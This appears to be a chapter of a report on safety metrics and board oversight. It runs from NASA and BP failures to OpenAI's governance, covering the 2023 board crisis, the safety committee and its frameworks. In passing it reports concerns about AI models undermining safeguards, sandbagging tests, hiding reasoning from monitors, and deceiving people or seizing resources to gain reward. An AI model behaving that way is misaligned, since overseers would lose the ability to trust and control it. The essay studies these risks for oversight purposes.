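The shuttle's record of 24 flights without a loss before Challenger's last mission also proved little. That record is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 12 percent, by the method used above for the clean hacking test. Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100, and 24 flights were too few to show which group was right.

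Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, warned his managers in July 1985 that a failed seal could kill a crew. On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues advised against launching if the joints were colder than 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers disputed the evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the argument. A seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

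NASA lost Columbia 17 years later, after a similar series of anomalies that had seemed harmless. On most flights, pieces of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank. The original requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but NASA came to treat the damage as routine maintenance. In January 2003, a piece of foam struck Columbia's left wing about a minute after launch. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them, and the mission's leaders heard that the strike posed no danger. During the return to Earth, hot air melted the damaged area and the shuttle broke up, killing another seven astronauts. The Chemical Safety Board, which modelled its Texas City investigation on the Columbia inquiry, cites that inquiry's conclusion that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

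The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already named this process the *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers see damage that the design does not allow, study it and decide that the risk is acceptable. The next flight returns safely, so they treat the damage as normal and compare later damage with this new standard instead of the original design. Vaughan argued that nobody had to break a rule or knowingly gamble with lives, because at each step people followed NASA's procedures.

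Texas City had a similar pattern. The Chemical Safety Board found that in the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and that operators did not report it.

One of the main criticisms of Vaughan's theory is that it attributes to culture what was due to power. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that managers under pressure to launch had simply overruled the engineers. On the final evening, Boisjoly and his colleagues plainly did not regard the danger as normal. Vaughan answered that concerns had to be backed by numbers in NASA's engineering culture, and that the engineers had few data to support their serious worry. Her theory explains convincingly why NASA kept flying with damaged seals for years, but it explains less well why managers had the final word once the engineers had objected.

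### Four different failures

These organisations made different mistakes, and a check that would have caught one could easily have missed another. Auditors could have verified every injury at Texas City and found the rate correct. BP's mistake was in what it inferred from the rate, and catching it required asking which accidents the rate covered. A director at an AI developer could similarly ask what a refusal rate covers when it is accurate but comes from a test written only in English.

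At JPMorgan the number itself was wrong. An independent expert might have found the spreadsheet error, and even a director with no mathematical training would have noticed something odd if the unit had had to show both models' results side by side. An AI developer that replaces a test or changes its scoring could run the old and new versions on the same model and report both results. METR did something similar when it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

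Silicon Valley Bank could have programmed its model perfectly and still misled itself, because the result depended heavily on a judgement about its customers. Its directors needed to see how much the result changed when that judgement changed. At both banks, the timing was also a warning sign, because each change made it easier to stay within a limit that was causing trouble. Banning such changes would be a mistake, though, as OpenAI had good reasons to abandon a coding test full of faulty problems. It would be fairer to ask managers whether they would have accepted the same evidence if it had made the risk look larger.

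NASA's staff recorded the damage and gradually changed their minds about what it meant, without needing to change a formula or an input. The obvious precaution is to write down beforehand which findings will stop a launch. OpenAI does part of this by setting test scores in advance, but the final decision is still a judgement, which leaves room for sensible exceptions and for the kind of reinterpretation Vaughan described.

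### How far the cases carry

All of these cases are famous because they ended badly. Adding Boeing's 737 MAX crashes or Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream, which are well known for the same reason, would not remove this selection bias. To know how dangerous it is to ignore a warning, one would also have to count the organisations that ignored warnings and came to no harm.

The inquiries contain a few such comparisons. Silicon Valley Bank had three times as many open warnings as similar banks, which averaged about ten each. Unresolved warnings are therefore common, and a bank that has some is not necessarily about to fail. The Baker panel found significant weaknesses in process-safety culture at all five of BP's US refineries, but only Texas City had suffered a disaster on this scale. These findings suggest that a faulty safety metric raises the risk of a disaster without making one likely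 in any given year.

Successful organisations are harder to study. The Baker panel included Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. In a short biography of him, the panel credited the nuclear fleet with an exemplary safety record over more than 128 million miles since 1953. That record shows that a large organisation can operate dangerous technology safely for decades, but the biography doesn't establish which of the Navy's practices were responsible.

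Challenger shows how much the missing cases can matter. On the evening before the launch, engineers concentrated on flights with damaged seals and found damage in both warm and cool weather, which made temperature look unimportant. The presidential commission later included the undamaged flights and found damage on only three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. Anyone who studies only disasters risks the same error.

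Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out thought that outcome had been more likely than people who did not know did. The warning at Texas City that someone would die within 12 to 18 months came eight days before the explosion, but the site had already had 23 deaths in 30 years, one every 16 months on average, so the warning was little more than a projection of the past rate. The consultants' survey is better evidence, because its findings on equipment, training and staffing matched many of the failures that investigators later identified. OpenAI's warnings of May to July 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, should be read with the same care.

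AI developers also have much less experience to learn from. BP could examine years of start-ups in the same tower, whereas a developer may replace its best model within months, and the old model's safe record is only limited evidence that the new one is safe. But developers can record nearly everything a model does and search the records for near misses, which gives them an advantage over a refinery.

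A long record is useful only if companies act on it. After serious accidents at BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, the British safety regulator told the company that injury rates were not a reliable measure of the risk of a major accident, but BP was still relying on them at Texas City five years later. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025), published for the twentieth anniversary of the Texas City explosion, connected it with a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, one of the five sites that the Baker panel had examined.

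## How safety information reaches a board, and how it gets lost

At BP and NASA, people close to the danger did report it, but those with the power to act often heard a weaker version or nothing. Directors of an AI developer can learn of a safety problem from management's reports, from safety staff directly, from a formal report that the company has broken its own rules, from a whistleblower or from the press. Different people control each channel, and each channel loses different information. The earlier invented case, in which a model refused only 70 percent of harmful requests in Portuguese, can illustrate these losses.

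### The channels

Directors get most of their information from management's reports. Executives choose what those reports cover, and each person who passes a result upwards tends to shorten it. If the engineer's doubt about Portuguese has to pass through four people, and each keeps it in the summary four times out of five, it has about a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) of reaching the committee, even if none of them is trying to hide anything. Doubts without numbers are the easiest to cut, and managers have a reason to cut those that reflect badly on their own work.

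Directors can also talk to safety staff without a manager in the room. The engineer could then mention the Portuguese result, if a director thought to ask. But executives often decide which employees the board meets, and staff may fear the consequences of bypassing them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, claimed that the company's HR department had warned him for sending directors a memo about poor security, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him for taking his concerns to the board. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company accused him of a leak, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

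Some developers, including Anthropic, have a procedure for employees to file *non-compliance reports* when they think the company may be breaking its own safety framework. The company usually appoints the people who decide whether a report is justified. A report can reveal that a team skipped a required test, but no rule in the invented case required a test in Portuguese, so the engineer would have no breach to report.

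A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing outside the normal chain of command, for example to a hotline or a regulator. The employee decides whether to speak, but the company designs the hotline and, within the law, controls what happens to the employee's career. In 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI to describe its whistleblower channels and "to whom those channels report", in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz. The reporting line matters because executives can filter the complaints if the hotline leads to them. Whistleblowing also suits accusations better than doubts, since an engineer who merely suspects that a test was too narrow is unlikely to risk her job over it.

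The last channel is the press. Journalists and their sources decide what to disclose, and directors who depend on them learn of a problem when everyone else does. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety staff, resigned in September 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. An article like this can alert a board to a general problem, but the press rarely reports the technical details directors would need to question a particular test.

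### What OpenAI's directors were not told

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had about as much formal power as a board can have. It ran the non-profit that controlled the company behind ChatGPT, had no duty to maximise investors' profits and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Three of its six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

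Much of what the public knows about this board comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in April 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now has a competing AI business, accused Altman, Brockman and others of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. In a recorded deposition (sworn pretrial testimony), McCauley said she had believed OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors. But this depended on executives keeping the board informed, and she came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported.

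OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that the board learned of the launch from social media and that she was used to directors not being informed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, then also a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release going ahead without any communication with directors. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) notes that Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but Toner had already given her account publicly in 2024. Both women must have meant the directors who did not work at OpenAI, since the others were running the company that launched the product.

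Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, answered Toner and McCauley in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. If so, the launch may not have seemed an important safety decision at the time, and the directors' ignorance of it is only modest evidence of a blind spot. But the executives still decided that the launch was too minor to mention, and the directors had no chance to disagree.

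### The Deployment Safety Board

The more serious complaints concern the Deployment Safety Board, a panel OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its largest investor, to review models before release. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and described the panel's work as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Even if directors were truthfully told that the panel had approved a model, they would therefore have learned less than they might have assumed.

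Some of these statements were apparently untrue. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman told directors in late 2022 the panel had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one.

Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the panel's approval. By Hagey's account, an outside director learned of it from an employee who stopped them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting, at which Altman had not mentioned it. When the New York Times asked about the tests in 2024, Microsoft denied that they had used GPT-4, then admitted it after the article appeared. The episode was one of the warning signs that led the board to dismiss Altman, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.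 Either Altman knew of the breach during the meeting and withheld it from the directors, or he didn't know about it even though an ordinary employee did.

The third dispute, from 2023, concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go before the panel. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she said "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and found that Kwon's account did not match Altman's, according to Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026). Her testimony is strong evidence that the two accounts differed, but weaker evidence that Altman lied, because he could have misunderstood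 his lawyers. It also concerns what he told an executive, not the board. But if Murati had not checked, she might have repeated the mistake to directors in good faith.

In two of these cases, someone found the discrepancy by going to a second source, the panel's paperwork in one and the lawyer himself in the other. In the third, a director heard of the problem by chance.

### The dismissal and the review

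Sutskever had been weighing his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the board acted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, based largely on screenshots from Murati. He did not show it to Altman because he feared Altman would make the problems disappear. The memo gave directors information that had not passed through the chief executive, but Sutskever admitted that some of it was second-hand and that he had not checked it with the people involved.

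On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, stating without examples that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Khaleej Times reported that Murati, who became interim chief executive, wanted Altman to stay and pressed directors for a fuller explanation. She feared that OpenAI would fall apart. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the company agreed to bring Altman back. Toner and McCauley left the board.

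The new board hired WilmerHale, a law firm, to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. WilmerHale had examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because the relationship had broken down and directors had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the board had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

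OpenAI's new board said it had full confidence in Altman, and announced a whistleblower hotline and stronger rules on conflicts of interest. In their Economist article, Taylor and Summers rejected Toner's and McCauley's claims and wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming during six months of almost daily contact. Altman apologised in March 2024 for how he had handled a disagreement with a former director who he believed was harming OpenAI.

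WilmerHale's conclusion is compatible with much of what the former directors say, because a board can lose trust in a chief executive without believing that any of his products is dangerous. But some of the statements that made the directors distrust Altman were about safety reviews, and directors who doubt such statements can no longer tell whether a product is dangerous. OpenAI's summary does not mention the Deployment Safety Board, so readers cannot tell what WilmerHale concluded about the three disputes.

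Altman's return also changed who sat on OpenAI's board. Piedmont Exedra reported that Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. BP's directors, who had no background in refining, are an example of why this might matter. Directors can't ask to see the paperwork behind a safety panel's approval unless they know it should exist.

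### What the trial settled

Former directors and executives repeated their main criticisms under oath at the trial. Murati described the false statement about the legal department, but she had wanted Altman to keep his job and said her criticism was entirely about how he managed.

In the exchanges that Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* described, Altman did little to rebut these accounts in detail. Asked whether he was honest, he said, "I believe so", and then changed his answer to "yes". When Musk's lawyer raised criticisms by Murati and others, Altman repeatedly said he had not seen their testimony. He also testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

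David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert on non-profit boards. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His reasoning is sound, since a lucky outcome does not make the next report to the board more reliable, but his answer is not evidence that Altman did this. Musk's side had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000, by his own estimate.

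On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The jury deliberated for less than two hours and did not decide whether OpenAI had acted lawfully, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The verdict therefore does not settle whether Altman misled the board. Musk said he would appeal.

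Nearly every witness had a stake in the dispute. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had failed, Murati runs a competing AI company, and Altman was defending his job. But Toner, McCauley and Murati did not share Musk's interests, and they separately described unreliable information from Altman. Their testimony and Hagey's reporting make it likely that the outside directors received incomplete and sometimes wrong information about safety reviews. This evidence does not show that Altman intended to deceive them each time, or that any customer was harmed as a result.

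The board could dismiss Altman but had no reliable way of finding out what he was doing. Its outside directors had no staff to check whether a model had passed its review, and they worked in secret because they believed a proper inquiry would alert him. The secrecy weakened their position, because they could not convincingly explain the dismissal to employees who had heard none of the evidence. Better information might not have been enough to keep Altman out, since most employees wanted him back and many stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. But it would at least have let the directors put specific, checked facts to him before they dismissed him.

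### Three safety researchers, October 2026

OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety employees for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Tomek Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the testing organisation, when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to inspection. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

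The inquiry that led to the dismissals began after a press article in September about the design of OpenAI's model Astra. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and safety staff read it for signs of misbehaviour. Astra's design reportedly makes some of its reasoning harder to see. OpenAI's security staff suspected the three of leaking details to an outside safety researcher and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their messages to the researcher to disappear, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

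On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight and advisory groups. Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they were the source of the article, which they said had damaged their own work. Korbak had tried to follow rules that OpenAI was still writing during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the company to remove that access when she no longer needed it. She had also accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes.

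OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). Later in October, OpenAI cited a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no public details (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). The researchers said they had never received a written explanation. Korbak said the company had told him only that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, which had been his job (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

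Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers", Common Dreams reported. The term doesn't quite fit the researchers' own account, since they say they leaked nothing and spoke to outsiders as part of their work. If they are right, OpenAI punished ordinary safety work, but if OpenAI is right, they broke rules that any company with valuable secrets would enforce. They may also have done what had been normal during a chaotic summer, after which OpenAI applied its rules more strictly. OpenAI has not published the evidence from the investigation, so outsiders can't decide between these explanations.

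Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may become more cautious. Wang said she was worried that they would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". This is a prediction by someone in dispute with the company, and OpenAI says it has highly critical debates about safety every day. OpenAI has also since signed agreements with four outside evaluators, so it did not use the dismissals to abandon outside assessment, as the researchers had feared it would. A board would find it hard to measure the effect on staff, because a later drop in reported concerns could mean either that there were fewer problems or that people were afraid to report them.

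The researchers wrote to the people who oversee OpenAI's management, but its research leaders, who are part of that management, gave the public reply. Committee members who wanted to judge the case for themselves would need to read the investigators' evidence and speak to the three researchers.

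## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May 2024, six months after Altman was dismissed and reinstated as chief executive, OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), to which the three researchers later wrote. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees joined them, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Six of the nine founding members therefore worked for OpenAI and were reviewing procedures that they or their colleagues ran. The committee's first task was to review the company's safeguards within 90 days, but it could only make recommendations to the full board.

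As a result of that review, OpenAI decided to make the committee independent. In September 2024 it announced the members, none of them employees: Zico Kolter, who directed the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair, with D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Managers would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases and report to it on models already in use. Members would also meet regularly with OpenAI's safety staff, which gave them a source of information besides management's reports. Together with the full board, they could delay a release.

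### Powers under the 2025 agreements

OpenAI at first planned to free its for-profit business from the non-profit's control. It changed the plan after the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened, and in October 2025 they let the business become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with the non-profit still in charge. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can remove them. It also held a stake of about 26 percent in the company, then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

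The committee stayed with the Foundation. Its powers appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, and among the commitments in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

| Power or duty | Terms | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The committee oversees how OpenAI and the companies it controls handle safety and security when they develop and release models. | Board resolution of 15 September 2024, unpublished |
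| Approval | The committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. | Contract between the Foundation and the company, unpublished |
| Safeguards and halts | The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds. | Agreements with both states |
| Observation | The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information its directors regularly receive, including on safety and security. | Agreements with both states |
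| Mission only | On safety and security, committee members and company directors may consider only OpenAI's mission. | The company's certificate of incorporation |

The approval right is the hardest of these to interpret. Despite its name, it may not require managers to wait for the committee's consent before they release a model. California's memorandum describes the right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had published six months earlier, does not require the committee's prior consent. The word "effective" may therefore mean only that the committee can stop what it objects to, provided it hears of the problem in time. The contract between the Foundation and the company should settle the question. OpenAI promised to give California's attorney general a copy but has not published it.

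OpenAI has also not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security", although both the approval right and the mission-only rule depend on this. For example, managers might bring a launch forward by a month, leaving less time for tests. If they treat this as a scheduling decision, directors can weigh stockholders' interests and the committee may have no say, whereas directors can consider only the mission if it is treated as a safety decision. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon raises the same classification problem, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed it.

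The power to halt a release that is within the thresholds is valuable because it lets the committee act on doubts about the metric itself. In the invented case of the biological weapons test, if the directors had heard about the Portuguese result, they could hold back the model even though it had passed with 98 percent. The chair's right to observe the company's board is less help in learning of such a result, because he receives what the company's directors receive. If managers leave the result out of the directors' papers, he won't see it there either.

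California has some means of enforcing its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, the two sides can take disputes to a court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. However, the state acknowledged in the memorandum that it relied on OpenAI's own description of its arrangements.

### The rules below the committee

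Executives well below the committee make most of OpenAI's safety decisions, applying the Preparedness Framework on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The framework and the group both date from December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

The April 2025 version of the framework affects what the committee is likely to hear about, because OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria. The danger must have a plausible route to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that track it. The harm must also be severe, impossible to cause in the same way with older tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy. A danger that nobody knows how to measure doesn't qualify, however serious it is.

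OpenAI lists some of the dangers that don't meet these criteria separately, for further research. In 2025 these included a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, to underperform deliberately in tests and to carry out long tasks without human direction. These abilities can still affect a decision. For example, if a model has reached a threshold in hacking and also shows that it can undermine safeguards, OpenAI requires evidence that its safeguards would still hold up. But these abilities have no thresholds of their own, so a report organised around thresholds could easily give them little space.

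OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The conditions are strict, but the executives who want to release a model also decide whether OpenAI has met them, subject to the committee's oversight.

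One provision could help information spread by allowing any employee to ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive material. An engineer who knew about the Portuguese result could check whether the summary included it and, if not, raise the omission.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 sorts models into three tiers of risk. The top tier for hacking has almost the same definition as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The newer framework mainly covers models released to the public, while the Preparedness Framework also covers some that only employees use. OpenAI's legal department manages updates and presents important ones to the committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for EU purposes.

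Not For Private Gain calls the Frontier Governance Framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, with no instruction to stop developing a Critical model and only an option to consult outside experts. OpenAI had already addressed this kind of worry when it introduced the newer framework, describing the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. Both descriptions can be accurate. California can fine a developer that breaks the framework it publishes under state law, and OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as that document. The stricter promises in the Preparedness Framework therefore depend more on OpenAI's own discipline and on the committee.

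### Astra and the missing standard

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI described the safeguards that a model at the High threshold would need, but not those for a Critical model. The framework required a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified them, and OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. An outside forum post on the new version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI had yet to work out its response to Critical capabilities.

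Sixteen months later the framework had not changed. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI paused part of its training work, then restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical under the unrevised framework.

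Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends on what counts as specifying a safeguard. Not For Private Gain argues that the company improvised. OpenAI could answer that the framework does not say where safeguards must be listed, and that it had listed measures for Astra, such as isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection against model theft. On that reading, OpenAI followed the instruction to halt until it had safeguards, and failed only to update the framework first, as it had said it expected to.

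The defence is reasonable as far as the wording goes, and OpenAI could not have known in April 2025 exactly what a Critical model would be able to do. But the staff who settled the safeguards in August 2026 already knew which model had to meet them and that the company wanted to release it soon. It helps to write the standard first because people easily adjust a standard to fit the hardware in front of them, as NASA's engineers had shown. OpenAI had published the gap, so the committee could have asked for a standard at any time in those 16 months. The public record does not show whether it did.

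OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. In late September it issued guidelines for one kind of training and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November OpenAI described new safety reviews at each stage from training to release, and wrote that its determinations "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews the test results of every model in scope. The looser wording may only reflect the style of a blog post, but outsiders cannot tell whether the group's review is still compulsory until OpenAI publishes the new rules.

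### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee has used its powers comes from the trial of *Musk v. Altman*. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many others, the committee had delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said the committee had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript and, although it opposed the restructuring, accepts the testimony as a sign that OpenAI is honouring the committee's power to halt releases.

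Kolter testified under oath about specific events, which OpenAI's staff could contradict if they had not happened. His answer also fits the committee's design, because directors need to request more data when a summary leaves out an assumption. His reference to a final review suggests that the committee examines at least some models before release, regardless of what its contract says about consent.

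He did not name the models, and the public doesn't know what worried the committee, how long the delays lasted or whether the models changed as a result. Whether two requests is a lot depends on how many releases the committee reviewed. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. A better test of its authority would be a case in which managers badly wanted to release a model and the committee refused.

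The testimony weakens one earlier criticism. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the non-profit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. Two requests for delay are some evidence that it has, because they came from a committee of the non-profit's board and concerned the business's main products, and managers apparently accepted them.

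Kolter also gave his evidence two months before the attack on Hugging Face. What the committee knew about the warnings that preceded the attack is not public.

### Part-time members and overlapping boards

Committee members have other jobs, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. These appear to be the grantmaking and general operations staff it announced in March 2026, and it had announced no others by early September. Without oversight staff, a committee member who doubts a test result has to investigate it personally or ask the managers who produced it.

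OpenAI's agreement with California requires the company to provide the Foundation, free of charge, with the employees and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore insist on a team of analysts for the committee. It could also hire its own, which might be better, because analysts lent by the company would eventually return to work for the managers they had checked. If the committee has no staff, the most likely explanation is that the Foundation's directors have not asked for any, perhaps because they think briefings and meetings with safety staff are enough.

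Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company. When a lawyer asked him during testimony whether the non-profit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not and described it as a "grantmaking organization". He said the company was the part of OpenAI that does research and "ensures safety". The question was about research, and it makes sense for the people who build a model to do most of the safety work on it. But the attorneys general had kept the Foundation in control so that it could check that work, and Taylor did not mention this role when he described the Foundation.

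The Foundation and the company also share almost all their directors. In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, sat on the company's board. If the committee still had the four members OpenAI named in 2024, three of them sat on the board of the company they were overseeing. Several of the shared directors also lead firms that do business with OpenAI.

One argument for the overlap is that directors who sit on the company's board see its plans and budgets early, while a separate group might be easier to keep uninformed, as the outside directors were in 2023. The mission-only rule should also remove the conflict between directors' two roles when they decide on safety. But people who have backed a launch on one board are unlikely to reexamine it on the other, and they may not notice that a commercial decision affects safety. The agreement requires annual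 training on their duties to each board, which the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked what would protect the Foundation's independence.

Much of this criticism comes from Not For Private Gain's assessment, written by lawyers who work for Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and consider the restructuring a major loss for the public. OpenAI does not appear to have replied to it. The assessment's facts about board membership and hiring are easy to check, and the group gives OpenAI credit on several points. Some of the group's judgements go further than its evidence. The group rates OpenAI as potentially in breach of the mission-only rule because of the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, but directors can make a bad safety decision without considering stockholders' interests.

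### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation credited him with helping to define the field of AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a method of training models on human judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and later advised the US government's centre for testing AI models. He kept that post but will take no part there in matters concerning OpenAI or in any evaluation of models.

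In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI developers, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of their systems to an acceptable level. One of his two main reasons was that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research themselves. Each improvement would then speed up the next, and progress might become too fast for people to keep the systems safe. The other was that developers train these systems to obtain as much reward as they can, which might lead a system to deceive people or seize resources if that brings in more reward. He thought recent incidents had shown that this possibility was more than theoretical.

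He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. These figures imply that he expects the danger to grow, because if the first year passes safely, the risk in each of the following two is about 6 percent. He called the numbers subjective beliefs and did not claim to have derived them from a model.

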